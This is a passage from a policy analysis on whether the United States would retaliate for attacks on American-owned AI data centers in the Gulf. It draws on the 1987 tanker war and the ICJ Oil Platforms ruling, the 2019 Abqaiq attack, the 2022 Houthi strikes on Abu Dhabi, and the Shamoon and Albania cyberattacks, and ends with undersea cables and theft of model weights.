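| August 10, 1987 | Texaco Caribbean | Panama | Mine | No strike on Iran |
| October 15, 1987 | Sungari | Liberia | Missile | No strike on Iran |
| October 16, 1987 | Sea Isle City | United States (reflagged) | Missile | Destroyed oil platforms |
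| November 15, 1987 | Lucy | Liberia | Gunboat | No strike on Iran |
| November 16, 1987 | Esso Freeport | Bahamas | Gunboat | No strike on Iran |
| February 7, 1988 | Diana | Liberia | Frigate | No strike on Iran |
| April 14, 1988 | Samuel B. Roberts | United States (warship) | Mine | Praying Mantis |

The United States described all five foreign-flagged ships in the table as American-owned, and one of them, the Esso Freeport, was carrying oil to Louisiana. Washington blamed Iran for every attack listed but retaliated for only two of them, both against ships flying the American flag.

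The Sungari and the Sea Isle City are the best comparison, because they were hit in the same waters a day apart and differed mainly in their flags. The comparison is imperfect, since Reagan may have been reacting to two missiles in two days, or to the wounded. But the three later attacks on American-owned ships under foreign flags make the flag a more convincing explanation.

A US flag on a tanker was not enough to guarantee US retaliation for an attack, as the Bridgeton shows. The United States also wanted to be able to say who was responsible, and it was more willing to retaliate forcefully for an attack on a warship than for one on a tanker.

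It is unclear whether the reprisals deterred Iran. There is no record of an Iranian attack on an American-flagged merchant ship between October 1987 and April 1988, though Iran kept attacking American-owned ships under other flags. Iran may have learned which attacks would bring reprisals, but the pattern is also roughly what one would expect by chance, since few ships were American-flagged. If Iran laid the mine that hit the Roberts, that suggests it was still willing to take risks as long as it could deny responsibility.

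On April 29, 1988, the United States extended the Navy's protection to all neutral shipping in the Gulf. This covered ships like the Sungari, which the earlier policy had left unprotected, but it also created more chances to clash with Iran. In July the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner.

### The Oil Platforms judgment

Iran sued over the platforms in 1992, and the International Court of Justice (2003), the UN court for disputes between states, decided the case eleven years later. The United States had told the Security Council that it acted in self-defense. Under the UN Charter, a state may use force in self-defense if it has suffered an armed attack, meaning a sufficiently grave use of force.

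The Court required the United States to prove that Iran was responsible for attacks on the United States itself, and that those attacks were among the gravest uses of force. The United States also had to prove that its response was necessary and proportional, and that the platforms were legitimate military targets. (Whether an attacker may lawfully hit a data center is a separate question.)

The United States' argument about the Sea Isle City failed because it could not prove that Iran had fired the missile. It had no missile fragments, the judges found the satellite pictures unclear, and a Kuwaiti officer who had seen a missile pass overhead gave his statement ten years later. The United States also cited a threat by Ali Khamenei, then Iran's president, to attack Americans if they did not leave the region. The Court held that the threat did not prove Iran was responsible for any particular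 later attack.

The judges also thought that the incidents would not have amounted to an armed attack on the United States even if Iran had been behind all of them. Someone firing from more than 100 kilometers away could not have aimed at the Sea Isle City in particular, only at some target in Kuwaiti waters. No one had shown that the mine that hit the Bridgeton was meant for an American ship.

The Texaco Caribbean was carrying Iranian crude to Rotterdam when it hit a mine off the UAE. Iran and the United States disagreed about who owned the ship, but the Court saw no need to decide. The ship, "whatever its ownership, was not flying a United States flag", so an attack on it was not in itself an attack on the United States.

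The Court accepted that the mining of a single warship, such as the Roberts, might be enough to justify self-defense. But it found the mines' serial numbers "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" as evidence that Iran was responsible, and it considered Praying Mantis a disproportionate response to a mining that damaged one ship and killed no one.

The International Court of Justice agreed with Iran that the American attacks on its oil platforms were not justified, but it rejected Iran's claim. The claim rested on a 1955 treaty that protected commerce between the two countries, and the Court found that the attacks had not interrupted any such commerce. The Reshadat platforms were already out of action when the United States attacked them in October 1987, and it had banned imports of Iranian oil by the time it attacked other platforms in April 1988.

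Some of the judges therefore thought the Court should not have formally ruled on self-defense. Judge Buergenthal argued that neither side had asked for that finding. *The Contribution of the ICJ Judgment of 6 November 2003* (Ochoa-Ruiz and Salamanca-Aguado, 2018) defends the Court for applying the Charter's standard, and takes the strict view that a state suffering a smaller attack should go to the Security Council rather than use force. It also points out that the Court never directly answered the American argument that a series of attacks can justify force to prevent the next one. A government that wanted to retaliate would probably rely on that argument again.

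### From a ship to a building

An American-owned data center in Abu Dhabi resembles the Sungari more than the Sea Isle City. It would stand on Emirati soil, without the American nationality that reflagging gave the Kuwaiti-owned tankers. Under the reasoning the Court applied to the Texaco Caribbean, a strike on the data center would be an attack on the UAE, not on the United States, despite its American ownership. The United States would have an even weaker claim to have been attacked if Stargate UAE were struck, since an Emirati company probably owns the chips as well as the buildings.

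American forces could still have a legal right to respond through collective self-defense, in which one state helps another that has suffered an armed attack. The Court noted that the victim must request this help. The United States did not claim collective self-defense in 1987. To rely on it in Abu Dhabi, Washington would need a request from the UAE, and an Emirati government that feared further Iranian strikes might prefer not to make one. While the United States and Iran are already fighting, Washington has less need of a separate legal ground for each strike. The request would matter more to Britain or France, or if Iran attacked after a peace agreement.

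An attack on a data center is likely to leave better evidence than an attack on a ship. A mine can hit any ship that comes along, and missile fragments may sink. Drone wreckage falls on or near the data center, and because the building doesn't move, investigators can more easily show that the attacker meant to hit it. An air base next door would make that harder to show.

The comparison also fails because a data center cannot be reflagged. A ship carries its own nationality across the high seas, but a building falls under the jurisdiction of the state it stands in, and even an embassy stands on its host's territory. The Navy also had to escort the tankers only while they were sailing, and it could do so in international waters without any Gulf government's permission. A data center needs protection at all times, and American air defense crews can be there only if the UAE agrees.

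Reflagging the tankers drew on the credibility of a much older US commitment to protect ships flying its flag. The United States can also promise to defend a host state, as it has since done in various forms, but it then has to convince others that it will keep that new promise.

### Data embassies

A data embassy is the closest equivalent to a flag for a data center. It is a set of servers in one country that another country controls under its own law. Estonia opened the first one in Luxembourg to keep essential services running if it lost its data centers at home. Under the agreement the two countries signed in June 2017, Luxembourg provides the premises in working order, Estonia pays the lease, and Estonia's representative has access. The agreement also makes the premises inviolable, which for an embassy means that the host's police and other officials may not enter without permission.

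e-Estonia's *Data Embassy*, the Estonian government's own account, describes a site fully under Estonian control, with an embassy's immunity, but not an embassy in the traditional sense. Monaco made a similar arrangement with Luxembourg in 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

These protections mainly restrain the host. They stop a Luxembourg court from having the servers seized, but they don't protect the servers from a missile attack. Diplomatic law requires a host to take appropriate steps to protect an embassy from intrusion or damage, such as posting guards and keeping out mobs. It doesn't require the host to go to war over the building, or the visiting state to retaliate if someone destroys it. Estonia and Luxembourg do have a duty to defend each other, but it comes from NATO and would exist without the servers.

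Saudi Arabia and the UAE have proposed "digital embassies" to host the data of foreign governments and companies. Estonia did the opposite, moving its own data abroad to keep it safe. As CSIS describes the Gulf proposals, the foreigners would control their data and systems under their own national laws, wherever the hardware stood, and so avoid regulatory hurdles. That could reassure a bank or a ministry worried about Emirati courts. An attacker might also hesitate to destroy the records of a government it had no quarrel with. But a company that put its servers under American law would still have them in an Emirati building, and if a drone hit that building, the United States would be no more obliged to respond than it was when the Sungari was hit.

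## The attacks on Abqaiq in 2019 and Abu Dhabi in 2022

In January 1980, President Jimmy Carter made a promise about the Gulf that does not depend on whether a target flies the American flag. He was responding in his State of the Union address to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, which Washington saw as a threat to the Gulf's oil. Carter (1980), in *The Carter Doctrine*, told Congress that the United States would regard "an attempt by any outside force to gain control of the Persian Gulf region" as an assault on its vital interests, and would repel it "by any means necessary, including military force".

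Carter's statement is narrower than people often suppose. It concerns an attempt by an outside force to take control of the region, and he had the Soviet Union in mind. Iran is a Gulf state, and wrecking an oil plant with a drone is not an attempt to take control of the region. The statement was also not a treaty, so later presidents could interpret it as they liked.

Gulf governments seem to have expected more, and American behavior gave them reason to. Ronald Reagan said in 1981 that he would not let Saudi Arabia become another Iran, which seemed to extend the promise to revolution at home. When Iraq, another Gulf state, invaded Kuwait in 1990, the United States sent about half a million troops to protect Saudi Arabia and drive the Iraqis out. After that, rulers in Riyadh and Abu Dhabi could reasonably believe that Washington would protect them from any serious attack in return for oil,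 bases and arms purchases. But Iraq had sent an army across a border, and nobody yet knew how Washington would respond to an attack that only destroyed equipment.

### The attack of September 14, 2019

Before dawn on September 14, 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit two sites belonging to Saudi Aramco, the state oil company. A panel of experts that monitors the UN arms embargo on Yemen inspected both sites within a week. According to its report to the United Nations (2020), drones hit the processing plant at Abqaiq at least 18 times in nine minutes, and four cruise missiles hit the oil field at Khurais. Three more cruise missiles crashed in the desert. The attackers used at least 25 weapons in total, and the panel thought they had probably launched more, because a few tanks and one tower were undamaged while identical ones beside them were damaged.

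Abqaiq is the world's largest plant for removing hydrogen sulfide from crude oil and making the oil less volatile, which must be done before ships can carry it. It can process 7 million barrels a day, about 7 percent of world production. The attackers could therefore disrupt supply without hitting wells or pipelines. They aimed at the separator tanks and the tall towers that stabilize the oil. At Khurais, the missiles struck four of the five towers at the same spot in the lower third, between two pieces of equipment about three meters apart. An attacker with weapons this accurate could target a data center's transformers or chillers rather than its halls.

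Saudi Arabia lost 5.7 million barrels a day, more than half its production and about 5 percent of the world's supply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Attacks on Saudi Oil Facilities*. On the next trading day Brent crude, the international benchmark, rose from about $60 to $69 a barrel, its largest one-day increase in a decade.

Production recovered quickly. According to Aramco, Khurais resumed production after 24 hours, and Abqaiq was back to 2 million barrels a day three days after the attack. Aramco also reported no injuries and no missed shipments abroad. Production returned to its old level on September 25, according to Aramco's share prospectus, as cited by the satellite data company Ursa Space. Repairs took longer, and in early October the Saudi oil minister still did not expect full capacity until the end of November, according to Argus Media's *Saudi oil minister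 reaffirms production recovery* (2019). Even so, Brent was cheaper a month after the attack than before it, according to DiPaola's *Saudi Aramco Says Damage From Drone Attacks That Plunged World Oil Market* (2019).

Aramco kept its customers supplied by drawing on stored oil and pumping more from other fields. A data center operator with idle chips elsewhere can shift work to them, but it can't store computing for later use. Aramco also didn't need an American export license for the equipment it had to replace.

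### Why the air defenses missed it

According to openDemocracy, the defenders do not seem to have shot down anything and may not even have tracked the incoming weapons. The three missiles that landed in the desert appear to have fallen short on their own. The leak rate was therefore 100 percent, even though the site had a battery of Patriots (the main American air defense missile) as well as shorter-range missiles and guns.

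Part of the explanation is geography. The attack seems to have entered Saudi Arabia from the north, near the border with Iraq and Kuwait, while most of the air defenses around the plants faced east, according to the Washington Institute's *Plugging the Gaps in Saudi Arabia’s Air Defenses*. The weapons also flew low, and because the earth curves, radar on the ground can't detect a low-flying object until it is close. The Skyguard guns at Abqaiq were built to stop piloted aircraft. A weapons researcher told CNN (2019) that their crews would have had two minutes' warning or less, if the drones showed up on their radar at all.

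The crews facing Yemen had much more experience than those in the north. By Saudi count, the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls northwestern Yemen, had fired more than 2,400 drones, missiles and rockets across the border since 2015. Saudi units there had learned to have spotters tell radar operators where to look. In the north, nobody acted on reports from residents and social media that something was flying overhead. According to *U.S., Saudi Military Forces Failed to Detect Attack on Oil Facilities*, the United States and Saudi Arabia had both concentrated on the Yemeni border, and neither detected the launch.

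Satellite images also suggest that the Patriot radar at Abqaiq was switched off. A running Patriot radar causes visible interference in the public images from a European radar satellite. *Did Saudi Arabia Know an Attack was Coming?* found signs of the Abqaiq radar on only three occasions between 2017 and the attack, though the satellite passes about every five days and could have missed short periods of use. It also found that a Patriot radar came on at Saffaniyah, an oil plant closer to Iran, five days before the attack and for the first time in three years. It suggests that the Saudis expected an attack there and that Iran routed the attack around it. The timing could be a coincidence and the flight path is a guess, but if this explanation is right, the Saudis had a warning and defended the wrong plant.

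The Washington Institute recommended better training, radars to fill the gaps in coverage, and shared air-surveillance data among the Gulf states, since Kuwait's radar might have given the Saudis earlier warning. It did not think more interceptors would have solved the problem. The UAE's defenders in 2026 had the advantage of knowing which country was attacking them.

### Who launched it

The Houthis claimed responsibility within hours and said they had used ten drones. The same day, US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo blamed Iran and said there was no evidence that the attack had come from Yemen.

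On September 18 the Saudi defense ministry displayed the wreckage. Its spokesman, Colonel Turki al-Maliki, said that 25 weapons had come from the north and that Iran had "unquestionably sponsored" the attack, but that investigators had not yet found the launch site, according to the Saudi Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Aramco Attack Sponsored by Iran*. He did not explicitly accuse Iran of carrying out the attack, as The Iran Primer, a reference site on Iran, noted. But Pompeo called it an act of war, according to Dahlgren's *Saudi Arabia Displays Drones, Missiles Used in Oil Facility Attack*. The Houthis held their own press conference that day and changed their story, saying they had launched from three places and had used a new drone that could drop four separate bombs. They promised to show the drone soon but had not done so by the time the UN panel wrote its report.

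The panel tested the Houthi claim by estimating each weapon's range from its fuel capacity, fuel consumption and speed. The drone had a 25-liter tank and burned about 8.2 liters an hour, so it could fly for about three hours and cover 540 to 630 kilometers. An unnamed government told the panel about a second tank, which would extend the range to 900 kilometers at most. The cruise missile held up to 212 liters and burned 3.12 liters a minute, so it could fly for 68 minutes and cover about 800 kilometers. Houthi territory was about 1,200 kilometers from Abqaiq and 1,000 from Khurais. The panel called its range estimates very rough, but for the Houthi claim to be true, they would have to be too low by about 200 kilometers for the missiles that hit Khurais and at least 300 for the drones that hit Abqaiq. The damage also indicated that the weapons came from the north, not from the direction of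 Yemen.

The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen concluded that the Houthis had not launched the Abqaiq attack. It did not say who had, as The Iran Primer's *U.N. Report* noted. The panel sent its findings to the Security Council's sanctions committee on December 27, 2019, according to its *Final Report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2020), and they became public a month later.

A separate UN inquiry under the secretary-general examined where the weapons were made. According to Crisis Group, a research organization that studies conflicts, he reported in December 2019 that the UN could not yet independently confirm that they were Iranian. By June 2020 his staff had confirmed it. According to the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2020), a manufacturer had sold two of the cruise missiles' fuel sensors to its distributor in Iran in March 2018. The engines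 resembled ones that Iran had exhibited, and the US Navy had seized a shipment in November 2019 that contained parts of an identical missile, with Persian markings on the navigation equipment. Iran's foreign minister said that the Americans had coerced the UN into relying on forged documents, according to Crisis Group.

| Date | Who | Conclusion | Days since the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 14, 2019 | Houthis | The Houthis did it | 0 |
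| September 14, 2019 | United States | Iran did it | 0 |
| September 18, 2019 | Saudi Arabia | Iran sponsored it; launch site unknown | 4 |
| December 10, 2019 | UN secretary-general | Iranian origin of the weapons not confirmed | 87 |
| December 27, 2019 | UN panel on Yemen | The Houthis did not launch it | 104 |
| June 11, 2020 | UN secretary-general | The weapons were of Iranian origin | 271 |

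Nine months later, the UN had still not said who launched the weapons. Iran had supplied arms to others, so showing that it made a missile does not prove that it fired it. The International Court of Justice had drawn the same distinction about Iranian mines. The UN's Yemen panel thought it highly unlikely that the Houthis had launched the attack from outside Yemen, such as from a ship or another country. Together with the direction of the attack, this makes Iran by far the most likely culprit. France, Germany and Britain had reached the same conclusion, according to a US government statement in Iran Watch's *Media Note on the United Nations Yemen Panel of Experts Report* (2020).

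A government usually decides within days or weeks whether to retaliate, long before the UN could finish inquiries like these. After an attack on a data center, it would have to act on its own intelligence or wait for the UN's findings.

### What the United States did

President Trump wrote the next day that the United States was "locked and loaded" but was waiting to hear whom the Saudis blamed and on what terms to proceed. A day later he said that the attack was on Saudi Arabia and not on the United States. The Saudis, who relied on the United States for protection, took nearly the opposite view. Al-Maliki said that the attack "was not against the Kingdom" but against the international community, according to Argaam's *Ministry of Defense* (2019).

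On September 20 the United States announced sanctions on Iran's central bank, more troops for Saudi Arabia, and faster deliveries of military equipment to its Gulf partners. By mid-October the Pentagon had promised the kingdom fighter squadrons, several Patriot batteries, a THAAD battery, and a total of about 3,000 additional troops. THAAD shoots down ballistic missiles at high altitude, so it could not have stopped any of the weapons that hit Abqaiq. Reuters reported in October that the United States had also carried out a secret cyber operation in late September against Iran's ability to spread propaganda.

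Apart from the sanctions and the reported cyber operation, the United States responded by trying to make further attacks less likely to succeed rather than by punishing Iran. It did not bomb Iran, make a new promise to defend Saudi Arabia, or say how it would respond to another attack on an oil plant.

Trump had little political support for a strike on Iran. Democrats in Congress insisted that he needed congressional authorization, and Republicans disagreed about whether he should retaliate at once or present the evidence first, according to The Iran Primer. Some members had already tried to require Congress's approval for any military action against Iran (Katzman and McInnis, 2019).

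Two other decisions by Trump suggest that deaths mattered more to him than the value of what Iran destroyed. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. Trump approved air strikes and then called them off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In December, rockets killed an American contractor in Iraq. The United States bombed the Iranian-backed militia it held responsible and, after a crowd attacked its embassy in Baghdad, killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani. The embassy attack complicates the comparison, but the two responses differed greatly. An attack on a thinly staffed data center would probably resemble the drone shootdown or the Abqaiq attack more than the rocket attack in Iraq.

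### Three views of the response

After the 2019 attack on Abqaiq, many people in the Gulf thought that the American commitment had failed. The attack had hit the world's most important oil plant, in Saudi Arabia, which had relied on the United States for decades, and the attacker had faced few consequences. The Washington Institute argued that Iran would keep escalating until the consequences became too severe, and that Washington had to restore deterrence by punishing it, though the Institute did not say that the American commitment had failed. It suggested pressure at the UN and quiet retaliation against key personnel or economic assets of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

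Others replied that Washington had broken no promise because it had never promised to respond to such an attack. Carter's words support them, since Iran was not trying to take over the Gulf. But this defense is little comfort to a Gulf government, because either way the attacker will put the chance of retaliation, p, lower than before. He has learned either that Washington may not keep its word or that no commitment covers another attack like this one.

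A third view is that restraint was the right decision. Nobody died, and production and prices recovered within weeks. The Congressional Research Service's *Attacks Against Saudi Oil Rattle Markets* warned that strikes on Iran could have put tankers in the Strait of Hormuz at greater risk. Much more oil passes through the strait than Abqaiq processes. Six days after the attack, the Houthis offered to stop firing at Saudi Arabia, and the UN panel recorded no Houthi missile or drone attacks on the kingdom in October or November.

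This third argument is probably the strongest about what the United States should have done in 2019, but it relies partly on facts that Trump could not have known that week. At the time, some analysts expected oil to cost $10 a barrel more no matter how fast the repairs went. It is also hard to tell whether American restraint encouraged Iran. Iran did not repeat an attack of this size on Saudi oil in the next few years, but Soleimani's killing may have deterred it, or it may have lost interest as its relations with Riyadh improved. The two governments restored diplomatic ties in 2023.

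The third argument also applies to data centers. Aramco's spare capacity and fast repairs made the attack less rewarding, but they also weakened the case for retaliating. A cloud company that can move its customers to another region within minutes would have the same two effects. In the simple model, good backups lower both B, the attacker's reward, and p. They are still worth having because they limit the damage whether or not anyone retaliates.

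### Abu Dhabi in January 2022

In January 2022, Emirati-backed fighters drove the Houthis out of Shabwa, an oil-producing province of Yemen. On January 17 the Houthis fired drones and missiles at Abu Dhabi. They hit a fuel depot of the state oil company ADNOC and killed three workers, two Indians and a Pakistani, whereas the Abqaiq attack had killed no one. A fire also broke out at a construction site at the airport. Few people doubted the Houthi claim of responsibility, unlike the one for Abqaiq.

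A week later the Houthis fired two ballistic missiles at Abu Dhabi. American troops at Al Dhafra Air Base took cover in bunkers while Patriot crews there and Emirati air defenses fired interceptors. Neither missile reached its target. On January 31 the Emiratis intercepted a third missile while Israel's president was visiting. The Houthis advised foreign companies to leave the UAE, saying it was no longer safe. The UAE presents itself to investors as the secure place in a dangerous region, so even a missile that missed could make it less attractive to them.

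At Al Dhafra, American and Emirati interests coincided. The crews had to decide within minutes, the missiles threatened their own base, and shooting them down carried little risk of a wider war. The United States left retaliation to the Saudi-led coalition, which included the UAE. The coalition bombed Yemen heavily, and one of its strikes killed dozens of people in a detention center. The United States sent a destroyer and F-22 fighters to the UAE but did not attack the Houthis until two years later, when they were firing on ships in the Red Sea.

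According to Crisis Group, UN investigators examined the remains of nine ballistic missiles, six cruise missiles and several drones that the Houthis had used against Saudi Arabia and the UAE since 2020, and again judged the missiles to be of Iranian origin. They could not determine when the ballistic missiles had left Iran. The United States condemned the attacks at the Security Council and told Iran to stop arming its proxies.

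Emirati leaders thought this response was slow and weak. They wanted the Biden administration to put the Houthis back on its list of foreign terrorist organizations, from which it had removed them a year earlier, but it did not. In February the UAE abstained on a Security Council resolution condemning Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which many observers took partly as a sign of its anger with Washington. Axios reported that the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, apologized to Abu Dhabi's crown prince, Mohammed bin Zayed, in March for taking too long to respond.

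After the apology, the Emiratis still wanted to know what Washington would do if the UAE were attacked again. In November 2022 Anwar Gargash, the UAE president's diplomatic adviser, said that the United States was still the country's main security partner, but that the relationship needed clear written commitments. Washington has since given several Gulf states written promises, though what they oblige it to do varies greatly.

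## The cyberattacks on Saudi Aramco in 2012 and Albania in 2022

In 2012, seven years before drones hit Abqaiq, a cyberattack erased data on tens of thousands of Saudi Aramco's computers. Saudi Arabia had no defense treaty with the United States, whereas Albania had one through NATO when hackers working for Iran attacked its government's systems in 2022. Comparing the two cases gives some idea of whether a guarantor responds to a cyberattack and how much a treaty helps.

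### Saudi Aramco, August 2012

On August 15, 2012, malware called Shamoon stole passwords from Aramco's computers, wiped their data and stopped them from restarting. It hit about 35,000 machines according to CFR's *Compromise of Saudi Aramco and RasGas*, or 30,000 according to Al Defaiya's *Cyber Attack Damaged 30,000 Saudi Aramco Computers* (2012). A company insider with privileged access to the network released the malware, according to CCDCOE's *Shamoon (2012)*, an entry in a legal database run by a NATO-accredited research center in Estonia.

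Aramco said on August 27 that it had restored its main internal network. Oil production had continued throughout because it ran on isolated networks, so the attack mostly disrupted office work. A similar attack would be more disruptive at a data center, because the computers an attacker would wipe are the ones that do the work customers pay for. But wiping a server usually leaves its chips intact, so the operator could reinstall the software far sooner than it could replace chips destroyed by a missile.

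A group calling itself the Cutting Sword of Justice said it had attacked Aramco to punish the Saudi royal family. Recorded Future's *Cyber Attacks in the Spin Cycle* reports that a further threat followed on August 22. Less than two weeks after the Aramco attack, hackers knocked the Qatari gas company RasGas offline. American intelligence officials blamed Iran for Shamoon, but CCDCOE notes that they offered no specific evidence. A 2013 National Security Agency memo, which The Intercept published two years later, attributed the Aramco attack to Iran and suggested that Iran had learned from a similar attack on its own oil industry in April 2012.

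The United States did not openly retaliate. In an October 2012 speech, Leon Panetta, then secretary of defense, called Shamoon probably the most destructive cyberattack the private sector had suffered so far. He also warned about Iran's growing abilities, but did not directly accuse it of this attack. He said the United States needed the option to act against an imminent cyberattack that would cause significant physical destruction in the United States or kill American citizens, and the attack on Aramco met neither condition.

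The United States did respond publicly, though slowly, when the victims were American companies. In 2016 the Justice Department indicted seven Iranians for flooding American banks' websites with traffic between 2011 and 2013. Those attacks did less damage than Shamoon. The United States may have responded to Shamoon in secret, and Iran might have noticed, but nobody else could have learned anything from it. A new version of Shamoon hit Saudi government bodies in November 2016.

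### Albania, July 2022

On July 15, 2022, hackers attacked the Albanian government's computer systems with ransomware, which locks files, and a wiper, which erases them, and online public services went down. The hackers had broken into the network about 14 months earlier and had been copying emails from it since, according to *Iranian State Actors Conduct Cyber Operations Against the Government of Albania* (2022), a joint report by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI.

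Iran's grievance was that Albania sheltered the Mujahedin-e Khalq (MEK), an exiled Iranian opposition group that once carried out bombings in Iran. The Iran Primer recounts that Albania took in thousands of MEK members in 2014 with American backing. Albania accepted a risk partly as a favor to Washington. A government that hosts American AI data centers accepts a similar risk, though it also hopes to make money.

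On September 7 Prime Minister Edi Rama blamed Iran, cut off diplomatic relations and gave its embassy staff 24 hours to leave. No country had broken off relations over a cyberattack before. Iran denied responsibility and called the decision unfounded (Zaimi, 2022, *Iran's Balkan front*). The United States publicly agreed with Albania the same day. FBI and Microsoft teams had already spent weeks in Albania helping to investigate the attack and repair the damage.

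On September 9 the US Treasury sanctioned Iran's intelligence ministry and its minister. The ministry was already under US sanctions from three earlier orders, so the new ones probably had little effect on it. Hackers hit the Albanian police's systems that day, and Albania blamed the "same aggressors". In the simple model, Washington had shown that p, the chance of some response, was high for an attack on a treaty ally, but that C, the harm the response did to the attacker, was low.

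NATO's reaction was weaker. Its members condemned the attack and "acknowledged" that Albania and other allies had blamed Iran, but did not jointly blame Iran. They promised to help with Albania's defenses and mentioned "possible collective responses" to cyber threats.

The treaty probably helps explain why the United States imposed sanctions over the attack on Albania but stayed silent over Aramco, since the White House statement twice called Albania an ally. But by 2022 the United States was also much more willing to name and sanction foreign hackers than in 2012, and it had better evidence.

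### Why Albania did not invoke Article 5

Rama told Politico that Albania had considered invoking Article 5, NATO's commitment to treat an armed attack on one member as an attack on all (*Albania weighed invoking NATO’s Article 5 over Iranian cyberattack*, 2022). It never did, and his September statement suggests one reason. He said the damage was minimal compared with what the attackers had wanted, every system was working again and no data had been permanently erased. The White House said the attack had destroyed government data, but even on that account nobody died and no building burned. Rama would have found it hard to reassure Albanians that the attack had failed while asking 29 other governments to treat it as an act of war.

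Albania might also have been worse off asking NATO to invoke Article 5 and being refused than not asking. NATO decides by consensus and had invoked the article only once, after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Iran and Russia would have learned from a public refusal what they could do to a small member without risking a military response.

At their 2014 summit in Wales, NATO members declared that cyberattacks could harm modern societies as much as conventional attacks, and that NATO's governing council would decide case by case whether a cyberattack triggered Article 5. At the Brussels summit in June 2021, 13 months before the attack on Albania, they added that the cumulative effect of significant malicious cyber activities might, in certain circumstances, amount to an armed attack.

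The word "cumulative" matters because most cyberattacks are too small to justify force individually. The United States had similarly argued that Iran's attacks on shipping in the 1980s should be considered together, and the International Court of Justice never directly answered that argument. NATO's members said in the Brussels statement that small attacks can add up, but they didn't say how many it would take.

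In April 2019 the American and Japanese foreign and defense ministers likewise said that a cyberattack could, in certain circumstances, be an armed attack under Article V of the US–Japan security treaty. The two governments would decide case by case after consulting each other.

These statements are vague on purpose, because an attacker who knew exactly where the line was could do everything short of it. But a vague line also lets an attacker escalate gradually, like Schelling's child wading into the water, and Albania's experience showed that wiping a government's computers was not enough to cross it. Under the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), in which legal experts set out how international law applies to cyber operations, whether a cyberattack is an armed attack depends on its scale and effects. The experts agreed that a cyberattack that kills people or causes serious physical damage could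 qualify, but disagreed about one that causes only severe disruption.

The NATO and Japanese statements explain how existing defense treaties apply to cyberattacks, but the United States has no such treaty with the UAE. Even if Washington declared that a cyberattack on the UAE could be an armed attack, it would still have to say what it had promised to do about armed attacks there.

### How a hosted AI site is exposed

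The industrial controllers that run a data center's pumps, chillers and electrical switches are computers, so an intruder could take them over and stop the chips without touching the chips' software. If the chips shut down before they overheat, the site can restart once engineers trust the controls again, which might take from hours to weeks.

Aramco kept its oil flowing because its production networks were isolated. Such isolation is getting harder to count on. A researcher at the security company Palo Alto Networks reports in *Unit 42 Threat Bulletin* (Mayne 2026) that the number of industrial devices exposed to the internet rose 332 percent in a year, as companies connected them for monitoring and efficiency. He advises executives to test whether their equipment is isolated instead of assuming it is. The advice is sensible, though his employer sells such tests.

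Staff accounts may be an easier way in. The insider at Aramco already had privileged access, and an outsider with an administrator's stolen password can do much the same damage. According to Mayne, Handala, which security researchers consider a front for Iran's intelligence ministry, reportedly uses phishing and companies' own tools for managing their machines. In March 2026 Israel's cyber directorate warned that attackers, some using real employees' logins, had deleted companies' servers and workstations.

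Stargate UAE's division of labor makes this worse. The companies that manage the buildings, run the cluster or provide the networking each bring their own administrators and suppliers, and an intruder needs only one account with enough access.

### The cables

Cutting an undersea cable is a physical attack, but like a cyberattack, it interrupts a service, usually kills nobody and is easy to deny. *Navigating Hostile Waters* (Mauldin, 2026) reports that cables fail about 200 times a year worldwide, mostly for routine reasons, so any single cut has a plausible innocent explanation. Some people accused the Houthis of cutting the Red Sea cables in 2024, but the group denied it, and CSIS notes that dragging anchors can also damage cables there.

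On May 9, 2026, Iran's military spokesman said the country would "impose fees on internet cables" in the Strait of Hormuz. By October, Iran had drawn up detailed plans to hit Gulf cables if the war resumed, according to The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026). Iran said there would be "no more red lines" if it were attacked again, and warned that it could also hit data centers and AI facilities linked to the United States.

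In early November, at least four ships linked to Iran slowed down, circled and switched off their tracking near important subsea internet cables, according to Ynet's *Iran-linked ships spotted hovering over subsea internet cables after threats, report says* (2026). This looks like preparation for sabotage, but three of the ships were tankers under American sanctions, which also have a commercial reason to hide their positions.

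Iran's Revolutionary Guards spoke of seven cables under the Strait of Hormuz, whereas an industry group counted five active ones in May, according to EconoTimes' *Iran Guard Cites Hormuz Cables* (2026), and the route carries less than 1 percent of the world's international bandwidth. Cutting them would barely affect most of the world, but it would greatly affect Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar, whose coasts lie entirely inside the strait. The UAE is better placed because it also has cable landing stations at Fujairah, on the Gulf of Oman, though traffic from there to Europe still depends largely on the Red Sea.

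The war has also made cables slower to repair and replace. The French company Alcatel Submarine Networks paused all its repairs in the region after Iran's May statement, according to the maritime data firm Windward, cited in The National (2026). Alcatel had not confirmed this. In March, Meta had already suspended work on 2Africa, a cable system meant to serve more than 3 billion people, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Stuck in Hostile Waters*. A cable outage would mainly interrupt inference. A company training a model in Abu Dhabi could probably continue if its data were already on site.

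### Theft

Stealing a model's weights doesn't interrupt operations, so the theft may go unnoticed for months. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists theft of weights among the main risks, along with covert access that would let an intruder spy on a model or manipulate it. Insiders can also steal weights, and host governments may have legal powers to make companies hand over data.

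Governments have usually treated the theft of secrets as espionage, which nearly all of them practice, rather than as a reason to use force. In 2015 the United States discovered that hackers had copied the personnel records of more than 21 million people from a federal agency. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, named China as the leading suspect and said one had to "kind of salute" the hackers. Washington has been stricter about the theft of business secrets for commercial gain. It indicted five Chinese officers for such theft in 2014, and the following year Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would engage in it.

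Model weights fit both categories, because they are a company's most valuable trade secret and may also have military uses. Judging by past practice, Washington would probably respond with indictments, sanctions or expulsions of diplomats, whichever category it chose. A red line backed by force would therefore do little to protect the weights. Their protection depends on the security terms in the chip licenses and on the companies' own defenses.

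China also has more reason than Iran to steal model weights. A state needs many advanced chips to make full use of a frontier model, and Iran, under sanctions and blockade, has few. Iran would gain more from shutting down an American-run data center in the UAE than from copying the weights stored there.

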